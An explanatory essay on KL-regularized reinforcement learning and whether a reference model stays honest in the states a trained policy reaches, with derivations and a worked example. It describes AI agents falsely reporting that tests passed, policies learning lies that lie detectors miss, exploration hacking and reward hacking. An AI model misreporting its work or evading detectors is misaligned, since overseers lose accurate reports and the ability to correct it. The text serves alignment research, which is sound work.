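# Auditing a reference model's honesty on the states an optimized policy visits

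## KL-regularized training, reference models and honesty

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes text, a scoring procedure gives the text a reward, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make well-rewarded text more likely. KL-regularized training subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model in training (the policy, π) moves away from a fixed earlier model (the reference model, π_ref). It is usually meant to limit drift, but it could also help keep the policy honest. If the reference is honest, a policy that starts to lie moves away from it and receives a larger penalty. Whether this works depends on how honest the reference is in the situations the policy gets into, which an audit of the reference model tries to measure.

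### The objective

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on the training that follows pretraining, writes the objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response the policy generates, r is the reward, and β, the KL coefficient, weights the penalty. The KL divergence is the expected value of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, measured in nats. The training code estimates it by sampling a response from the policy, computing the log-probability of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) under both models, and subtracting the reference's value from the policy's. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, that token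 adds ln 3, about 1.1 nats, to the estimate. Responses that only the reference would generate are left out of the estimate because the policy never produces them.

The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the reference's probability for each response multiplied by a factor that rises with reward. If a false answer earns one unit more reward than a true one, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds of the false answer by e^(1/β). That factor is about 7 when β = 0.5 and nearly half a billion when β = 0.05. At the smaller β, an honest reference gives almost no protection unless training stops well short of the optimum.

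The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning starts. That is often a supervised model, already trained on example responses, but some runs start directly from the pretrained model. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), a paper on games with several learning players, describes the penalty as keeping a model "anchored to a trusted reference distribution". Trusting the reference to be honest is an assumption that somebody has to check.

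Lambert reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents. He says that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a terminal agent he helped build, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. An audit of the reference is relevant to honesty only where developers keep the penalty and rely on it.

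### States, trajectories and occupancy

The formula above suits a single response to a single prompt. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this case as a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode then ends. If the response is instead viewed token by token, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and no outside input arrives between tokens.

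Agents differ in that they act over many steps with tools. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses a common notation in which the agent at step t conditions on a history (g, o₁, a₁, …, o_t), which is a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. Below, *state* means everything the model conditions on when it acts: the prompt, its own earlier text, tool outputs and other speakers' turns. (Work on reinforcement learning often reserves the word for the condition of the outside world, which the agent sees only partly.) A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

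The policy's actions change what it reads next. If a coding agent edits a file, the next test run prints different output, which becomes part of the agent's state. The same happens in a debate between two models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally defines each message as a function of the question and all the messages before it, so a debater who opens with a different claim may face different replies for the rest of the exchange. Two models that start from the same prompt can therefore each end up in states that the other would almost never reach.

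The *occupancy* d_π(s) of a state s under a policy π is the expected number of visits to s in a trajectory, divided by the expected number of states in a trajectory. Long histories rarely repeat word for word, so in practice we use the occupancy of a kind of state, such as "the tests have just failed".

Over a whole trajectory τ, with total reward R(τ), the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[R(\tau)-\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

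The sum has one term for each action. Tool outputs and an opponent's replies contribute nothing, because their probability given the history is the same whichever model is acting.

### What counts as dishonest

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it. It defines inaccuracy as having a false belief. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is therefore inaccurate but honest, and a model can lie by saying something true that it believes is false. The paper counts a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief if the answer stays consistent across related questions.

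*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition for software. A system has an "honesty bug" when the task requires faithful communication and the system makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at that moment. A model that plays a werewolf in a party game and claims to be a villager does not have an honesty bug, because the game permits deception. Omissions and hints also fall outside the definition. In one example, an agent notes in its reasoning that one test failed, then immediately reports that all tests passed. This is evidence of an honesty bug, provided the written reasoning reflects the model's judgment. If only the test log survives, the report is still false, but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive".

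This standard is demanding. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, points out that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, so behaviour alone may not be enough to tell which belief a model holds. A narrower definition avoids some of this difficulty by comparing the model's statement with what its context says. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this by checking an agent's claims against its own tool records, which are already in the context when the agent reports.

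The narrower definition does not cover statements about anything the context does not settle. It also counts an agent as dishonest for misreading a long log, which the belief-based definition would not. An audit has to use one definition for both models. Under that definition, the *dishonesty rate* at a state is the probability that the model's next statement there is dishonest, written q for the reference and p for the policy.

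### Why anyone wants an honest anchor

Debate is a method for training systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides between them, and the training procedure rewards them accordingly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue from such training to the safety of a research agent. The game is meant to have honesty as its equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can gain by changing strategy. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater breaks an answer into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. An honest prover can win if it finds an argument that small changes in those probabilities do not overturn. (Both works measure success by correct answers, which in the terms used above is accuracy.)

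*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that gradient-based training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Models might also avoid trying strategies that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces those strategies. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and concede that nobody yet knows how to rule it out robustly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) observes that the win rate can stay steady while both players keep changing, so a steady win rate doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium. Even a model that did reach the equilibrium could leave it when deployment brings new kinds of questions, which is why Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during deployment.

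A penalty towards an honest reference is attractive because it acts from the first step of training, whether or not the players have reached an equilibrium. But according to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), regularizing towards a fixed strategy in game-playing systems changes the equilibrium in a way that depends on that strategy. A reference that lies in the relevant states could therefore pull the players away from an honest equilibrium that the game would have had without the penalty.

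Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The trained agent may instead give the answers that its evaluators would judge true. This is a more general reason to look beyond reward for a source of honesty, but the theorem also applies to the reference model if feedback of this kind shaped it, and using that model as an anchor does not make it honest.

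### A coding agent that reports on its tests

The following example uses an invented coding agent and invented numbers. The agent edits code to fix a bug, runs the test suite and reports whether the tests passed. The latest test output is in its context when it writes the report, so it is in either a "tests passed" state or a "tests failed" state. Under the narrower definition of honesty, which the audit uses, writing "all tests passed" in a "tests failed" state is dishonest. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that neither the policy nor the reference ever reports a failure when the tests passed. An evaluator that reads only the report gives a reward of one for claiming success and zero for admitting failure.

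The incentive is plausible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an evaluator that credits a stated success without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. They annotated 435 reports from real development sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%).

That figure includes mistakes and overconfidence, so it is not a lying rate. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Among 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6.2% misreported the result of a check. The invented agent's lie is of this rarer kind, but it is a good example because the context makes the truth clear.

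Suppose that on ordinary tasks, the reference model working alone writes 20% of its reports in a "tests failed" state, while the optimized policy writes 50% of its reports in that state. The policy gets the same reward for claiming success whether or not the tests pass, so it has learned during training to stop debugging early.

| Measurement | Share of reports due in "tests failed" states | Dishonesty rate in those states | Dishonesty rate over all reports |
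|---|---|---|---|
| Reference on natural prompts | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Policy on its own states | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Reference on the policy's states | 50% | 20% | 10% |

*(All figures invented.)*

For the top row, a developer gives the reference ordinary tasks and lets it work from start to finish. Benchmarks with curated prompts are similar. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that put a model under pressure to lie, gave them to 30 models, and listed lying rates from 26.6% to 63.0% for ten of these, all from early 2025 or before. Such a test can show that a model lies under pressure, but people chose the situations, whether or not a policy would reach them. The middle row is an evaluation of the trained agent itself.

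The bottom row shows the audit, in which the policy works until its report is due and the reference then writes the report. In the example, the reference's dishonesty rate is ten times the rate on natural prompts. The larger share of failed tests would alone have raised the rate from 1% to 2.5%. The rest of the rise comes from the reference lying more often in the "tests failed" states the policy reaches than in those it reaches itself.

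A developer who had only the 1% and 15% rates would conclude that the policy had moved away from an honest reference, and might raise β to pull it back. But as long as the policy kept reaching the same states, a larger β would pull it towards a model that is dishonest in 10% of its reports there.

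## Why the reference model's honesty matters where the policy goes

Raising β would fail in the invented example because the KL penalty compares the two models only in the states the policy visits. In each of those states, the amount of lying the penalty allows depends on how often the reference would lie there. Both points follow from short derivations.

### The penalty over a whole trajectory

Write a trajectory τ as s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T. Its probability when the policy acts is

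$$P_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where P describes the environment: the tools, users and other speakers that respond to the agent. If the reference acts instead, π_ref replaces π and the factors in P stay as they are. They cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves the sum of log-ratios that the trajectory objective penalizes. Given s_t, the policy draws a_t from π(·|s_t), so the average log-ratio at that step is the KL divergence between the two models' action distributions in s_t. Therefore

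$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The right-hand side equals the average trajectory length times the sum, over all states s, of the occupancy d_π(s) times the KL divergence at s. The same identity holds when each token counts as an action, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to split the penalty on a whole response into per-token terms.

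A state that the policy never visits has an occupancy of zero, so the reference's behaviour there doesn't affect the penalty. Suppose two reference models differ only in that one of them lies whenever a test run times out. If the policy never causes a timeout, the penalty is the same with either model. Likewise, a reference's honesty in states that the policy no longer reaches adds nothing to the penalty on a lying policy. If the policy later begins to explore such states, the reference's behaviour there affects the penalty in proportion to how often the policy visits them.

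At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical and visit the same states, so an honesty score from ordinary tasks describes the reference model correctly. The score becomes less relevant as the policy learns to act differently.

### How much lying the optimum allows

Let p be the probability that the policy's next statement in a given state is a lie, and q the same probability for the reference model. Let Δ be the lie's advantage in value over the truth. In the equations of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), value is the rewards expected from that point on, minus the KL penalties expected in later states. Δ is small if an honest report sends the coding agent back to work and it earns the reward later anyway, but Δ is the full unit of reward if the session ends with the report.

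With only two possible statements, one true and one false, the policy does best by maximizing

$$p\,\Delta-\beta\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the two lie-or-not distributions. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

This restates the general optimum from the previous section as odds of lying. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the objective is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique.

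Suppose Δ/β = 3, which multiplies the odds of lying by about 20. If the reference lies 1% of the time in this state, the optimal policy lies about 17% of the time, and if the reference lies 30% of the time, the policy lies about 90% of the time. For the policy to lie only 1% of the time under the same incentive, the reference would have to lie only about 0.05% of the time.

In the running example, the policy lies in 30% of its "tests failed" states, and the reference would lie in 20% of them. If this policy were at its optimum, and all those states were alike, the incentive would have multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.7. A developer who applied the same factor to the reference's 5% rate on natural prompts would have expected the policy to lie in about 8% of these states, rather than 30%.

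A real model can lie in many ways, and some lies earn more reward than others. The formula still holds if Δ is defined by comparing an exponentially weighted average of reward over the reference's lies with a similar average over its true statements. When β is small, the best-rewarded lies dominate the average over lies, even if the reference rarely writes them.

The formula describes the end point of training, and a run may stop well before it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a policy's objective value falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. At β = 0.001, a shortfall of 0.01 units of reward corresponds to a KL divergence of 10 nats. A policy's objective value can therefore be close to the best possible while its lying rate is still far from the predicted one.

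### A limit that holds for any policy

A second calculation needs no assumption about how far training has gone. Think of the model as first choosing whether to lie and then choosing the words. The chain rule splits the KL divergence in the state into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s)=\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)+p\,D_{\text{lies}}+(1-p)\,D_{\text{truths}}.$$

Here kl(p‖q) is the bracketed term from the previous formula, D_lies measures how differently the two models word their lies, and D_truths measures how differently they word their true statements. KL divergence is never negative, so kl(p‖q) cannot exceed the total KL divergence. More generally, sorting outcomes into coarser groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, which is a form of the data-processing inequality.

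If the KL divergence in the state is 1 nat and q is 1%, p can be at most about 36%. If q is 30%, the limit is about 96%, which hardly restricts the policy. Pinsker's inequality is better known but looser. It limits p − q to the square root of half the KL divergence, so p can be at most 72% when q is 1%, and the limit exceeds 100% when q is 30%.

A policy that always lies in the state has p = 1, so kl(p‖q) = −ln q, which is 4.6 nats for q = 1% and 1.2 nats for q = 30%. Suppose again that Δ/β = 3, with reward and penalty both measured in units of β. If the reference lies 1% of the time, switching from its behaviour to always lying adds 2.97 in reward but 4.6 in penalty, so the penalized reward falls. If the reference lies 30% of the time, the same switch adds 2.1 in reward and 1.2 in penalty, so the penalized reward rises.

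| Reference's dishonesty rate q | Policy's rate at the optimum, Δ/β = 3 | Highest rate possible at 1 nat | Pinsker's limit at 1 nat | Minimum KL for lying every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 36% | 72% | 4.6 nats |
| 5% | 51% | 56% | 76% | 3.0 nats |
| 20% | 83% | 86% | 91% | 1.6 nats |
| 30% | 90% | 96% | none | 1.2 nats |

The middle rows use the coding agent's reference model, whose dishonesty rate is 5% in the "tests failed" states it reaches itself and 20% in those the policy reaches. If its rate were also 5% in the policy's states, the policy's rate of 30% would require an average KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats per failed-test report. At the actual rate of 20%, the minimum is 0.03 nats. The minimum KL penalty for the same policy dishonesty rate is therefore about eleven times smaller, with β unchanged.

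The limit applies to the KL divergence in the state where the lie occurs, which an average over the session can hide. A 500-token session that averages 0.002 nats per token has a total of 1 nat, which looks like very little drift, but nearly all of it may come from the few tokens that state whether the tests passed.

### An experiment with lie detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence on honesty. Cundy and Gleave trained language models in a setting that rewards lies that a detector misses, and varied β.

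Cundy and Gleave's dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the background includes a log entry about an app that recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer denies any incident. Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive if the context directly contradicts it. The coding-agent example uses the same narrower definition.

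The lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a detected lie. At a true positive rate of 70%, meaning the detector catches 70% of lies, a policy that lied without regard to the detector would average −0.1, compared with 1 for an honest policy. Lying would therefore earn more reward than honesty only if the policy learned which lies the detector misses.

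Cundy and Gleave used these values to generate preferences between answers, and trained a reward model on those preferences. They made the reference model by fine-tuning Llama on the preferred answers for one pass. They then trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The KL penalty applied to whole answers, with a default β of 0.1.

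With a true positive rate of around 70%, about 90% of the policy's answers were lies that the detector missed when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β rose. With a true positive rate of around 90%, β had a much weaker effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the better detector missed so few lies that the reward model never learned to give them higher scores. They also trained policies with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own samples, and found that β made no significant difference.

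All these rates describe the trained policy. GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to held-out prompts, and in a separate check its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave also tested the reference model's honesty, in an appendix. They say it does not lie "at a substantial rate" and plot the results, but give no number in the text. The rate of lying stayed constant, or perhaps rose slightly, as the detector used in labelling became weaker. They report a rate of 22%, plus or minus 2 points, for the original Llama model and describe it as relatively high. The fine-tuned reference was therefore probably more honest.

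Cundy and Gleave took these measurements on prompts from the dataset, with the reference model writing each answer from its first word. For this experiment, that is close to an audit on the policy's states, because nothing the policy writes can change the prompt. The states can still differ partway through an answer. At β = 0.001, every answer from the policy followed a template that began with a note about responding with caution and then "Initial reports suggest". They did not measure how honestly the reference would continue from that opening. The difference would be larger for a coding agent, since its edits determine which test output it has to report.

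The experiment is good evidence that a strong penalty for diverging from a mostly honest reference can stop training from producing a dishonest model, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset. It doesn't test the role of q, because all the references had low dishonesty rates. Training the same policy against two references with clearly different dishonesty rates would test it.

### When the penalty is weak or absent

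Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller coefficients. This is the main objection to auditing the reference. If lying earns one extra unit of reward and the coefficient β is 0.04, the optimal policy would lie almost every time even if the reference lied in only one report out of a million. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the base model disappears from the objective.

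Training without the penalty is common in 2026, well beyond the agent recipes that Lambert describes. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a tool in a public training library, sets β to zero by default, and its manual says that excluding the term has become "common practice". Developers omit it for different reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) drops it to simplify the objective. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits it because the policy and the reference did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without it. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that writes reports on CT scans, and the small agents in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) were also trained without it.

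Other developers keep a penalty but make it small. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for training in the style of DeepSeek-R1 uses β = 0.001. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, lowers β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero after 80 steps. That schedule gave about 2% better accuracy than training with no penalty at all, because the model kept exploring for longer. That result may be a good reason to keep a KL term for a while, but by the end of the run no penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

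The KL penalty is more common when a learned model supplies the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as typical in training from human feedback, where a policy might otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe that recent work drops the penalty when rewards are rule-based, and warn that doing the same with reward models or AI judges risks reward hacking. Debate is one of these riskier cases because a judge decides the reward. But Ackermann and colleagues also found that penalizing the gradient's size worked better than the KL penalty across their experiments, so developers may drop the KL penalty here too. None of these works counts training runs, and the overall share without a penalty is unknown.

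A non-zero penalty weight β does not guarantee that training keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model either. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a β of 0.04 for its baseline, but in the experiments that train from scratch, the penalty is for moving away from a recent snapshot of the policy itself. The snapshot changes with the policy, so the penalty slows drift without tying the policy to an honest starting point. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, has the same weakness.

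The pull towards the reference also depends on how the KL term is implemented. Shah and colleagues show that if the training code adds the sampled log-ratio directly to the loss, its gradient averages to zero when the policy trains on fresh samples, so the term exerts no average pull towards the reference. The estimator that GRPO normally uses in the loss exerts a biased pull, so the tilted-odds formula is only approximate there. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient.

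Without a KL penalty, the starting model still has some influence. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a KL term as a contest between good and bad answers to one prompt. If the grader rewards bad answers more often than good ones, the share of bad answers grows towards 100% from any starting point above zero. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed the predicted reversal, though they measured correctness rather than honesty. The coding agent's evaluator rewards every false report in a "tests failed" state and no honest one, so in this model lying always takes over. The starting rate of lying affects only how long that takes, which could matter in a short training run. By the paper's equation, an agent that starts out lying 1% of the time needs about 11 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%.

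The starting model can also affect which of several equally rewarded behaviours a policy learns. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy without KL regularization collapses onto whichever successful strategies had the highest probability at the start. If honest and dishonest reports earned the same reward, the policy would tend to learn whichever kind was more probable under the starting model.

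So the objection is correct for much of current agent training, where the reference's honesty gives no lasting protection. A developer who does want to rely on the anchor can work out how strong it has to be. To keep the policy's dishonesty rate at or below a target p* at the optimum, β must be at least

$$\beta_{\min}=\frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}\qquad (q<p^*).$$

If lying earns one extra unit of reward and the target lying rate is 5%, a reference that lies 1% of the time requires a β of about 0.61. One that lies 0.01% of the time requires about 0.16, which is still four times the coefficient of 0.04 above.

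A coefficient that large would slow everything the agent learns. Because the penalty is a sum over actions, the developer could put a large coefficient on the report and a small one on the code edits. The policy would then be freer to reach states where the reference is less honest, so the developer would need to measure q in those states. If q is above 5% there, no coefficient on the report can meet the target, because even an unlimited one would only make the policy report as the reference does.

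## Why a reference model may be less honest in those states

In the invented example, the reference model lies four times as often in the "tests failed" states that the policy reaches as in the ones it reaches itself. Real models could show a similar gap for several reasons. The policy's states may differ from the reference's training data, and the reference may then give too much probability to bad behaviour or give a wrong answer confidently. The policy may have lied earlier in the session, and the reference may stay consistent with that lie. Training may also steer the policy towards states where the reference was always prone to lie. Very little of the evidence measures honesty directly.

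### Unfamiliar states

Many reference models are imitators, trained to predict what people write or do. Developers trust the imitator because they trust the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay very close to the imitator even when its KL divergence from those people is infinite.

This is possible because KL divergence depends on whose behaviour supplies the samples. Imitation training reduces the divergence averaged over what people do, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning averages over what the policy does. Suppose people never write a false test report, and the imitator writes one 0.5% of the time. Averaged over the people's reports, the divergence is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator looks nearly perfect. A policy that behaves the same way as the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite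 divergence from the people, because they give false reports zero probability. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences put no limit on the third.

More data should push that 0.5% down in familiar states, but the paper's main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It gives every program that could have produced the actions it has seen a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data well. The theorem is that once an event E happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how long a program must be to describe the reward, E and one number needed to find the policy, but not on how much human data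 the imitator has seen.

The proof starts from any program that predicts the people's actions. A second program, Δ_len bits longer, copies the first until E happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. The two make identical predictions until E, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. The second therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ_len) times the weight of the first. Every program has a partner like this, so together the partners hold at least that fraction of the total weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy at least that much probability, and following that policy diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.7 nats per extra bit.

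As data accumulates, fewer simple events are left to happen for the first time. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to a person's life, in which simple things still happen for the first time after many years.

For the coding agent, E might be test output in a format that no demonstrator ever saw. The rule "from now on, report success" is short, and an ideal imitator could have read millions of honest reports in the old formats and still be unable to rule out that people follow this rule in the new one.

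The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The predictor is also very different from any real language model, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A neural network might keep reporting honestly in a new format.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. A policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive each student reply was. Mixtral also served as the reference model. A constant penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the policy had found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They instead built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

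With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher mostly stopped talking. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the policy learned that empty teacher turns led to empty student replies. The first few empty turns used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of it. With 10 nats, the policy could not produce silence reliably, but it used nearly all its budget making silence more likely. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

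A budget of 10 nats lets a policy routinely do something the reference does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the reference model that imitates them.

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the average KL per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A policy has to make the switch only once, and in a longer conversation more of the text comes after the switch.

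This experiment measured silence, which is a simple bad habit but not a lie. The result is relevant to honesty because a stock report of success is also a simple habit. If the reference model assigns high probability to more such reports once some have appeared, a policy that has begun writing them can continue with little penalty for diverging from the reference.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of predictors that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three predictors give a false report probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 30%, and give the remaining probability to an honest report. The pessimistic imitator then gives the false report 0.1% and the honest report 70%, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 29.9%.

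If the set contains a correct model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. The KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the people, so any upper limit on the divergence from the imitator also applies to the divergence from the people. Requests for help become rarer over time, in that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

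Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, could be a step towards one. But they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Even a working version would need people available to answer its queries, and could prevent a system from behaving in useful ways that no person would have thought of.

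### Confident mistakes away from the training data

An ideal Bayesian imitator is unsure in new situations, but a neural network can be overconfident in them. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied reference models for simulated robots. Each reference is a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations. In every state, it predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over movements, with a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀² that is meant to express its uncertainty.

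Away from the demonstrations, the network ought to become less certain. Rudner and colleagues found that its variance shrank towards zero instead. Fitting the demonstrations rewards accuracy only where there are data, and nothing in that process teaches the network to be uncertain elsewhere. The KL divergence between two Gaussians contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where μ is the policy's mean. If σ₀² falls by a factor of 100, the same disagreement costs 100 times as much. The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the reference's guess in places where that guess has the least support.

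One experiment held the reference's predicted movements fixed and changed only its variance. The task was to unlatch and open a door with a simulated hand, and the predicted movements by themselves succeeded about 80% of the time. When the variance came from a neural network, an ensemble or another common method of estimating a network's uncertainty, the policies trained against the reference succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. When the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, the trained policy succeeded nearly every time.

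The references in this experiment predicted movements equally well, but using one as an anchor helped training and using the others nearly ruined it. Scoring each reference on its own would not have shown this difference.

Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from becoming enormous, but it did not solve the problem, because the penalty still steadily pushes the policy towards a poor action. Ensembles didn't fully prevent the collapse either, which is a reason for caution about using an ensemble to approximate Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator. Several networks trained on the same demonstrations can all make confident but wrong predictions in the same states.

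These experiments measured task success, and the Gaussian formula does not apply to language models, which choose among discrete tokens. But a similar failure could affect honesty. Suppose that in some unfamiliar state the reference writes "all tests passed" with 95% probability, although the tests failed. A policy that always reports the failure then has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference in that state, compared with 0.05 nats for a policy that always writes "all tests passed". The KL penalty would therefore discourage honest reports, and a larger β would make the policy less honest.

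In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the imitator is too permissive, so the penalty fails to rule out bad behaviour that the reward encourages. In the robot experiments, the penalty is strong and pushes the policy towards the bad behaviour. A developer who sees a low average KL divergence during training can't tell either case from a run without these problems.

### Earlier lies in the context

Suppose the policy wrote a progress note halfway through a session claiming that the tests passed, but the latest output shows that they failed. When the reference model takes over to write the report, the note appears in its context as its own earlier words. A model trained to continue text may predict that an author who has made a false claim will stand by it.

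Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models kept up a lie in the third study of *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. They told several models to deceive the user consistently, then asked questions about trivia, translation and arithmetic. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the model could answer correctly without the instruction. After an unrelated task, they returned to the subject of the first question.

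GPT-4o deceived in about half of its first answers or somewhat fewer, depending on where the instruction was placed. When it deceived again on the follow-up question, up to 87.61% of its answers were consistent with the original lie. With the instruction in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), OpenAI's o1 deceived again in 91.12% of follow-ups, and 75.36% of those answers were consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B deceived in 80% to 99% of their first answers, but in only 7% to 8% of follow-ups.

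All these models are now old. The design also cannot isolate the effect of the earlier lie, because the instruction to deceive was still in the context at the follow-up and the model may have lied again to obey it. The consistency figures leave out every case in which a model went back to the truth. Still, the results show that models given the same instruction can behave in opposite ways after a first lie.

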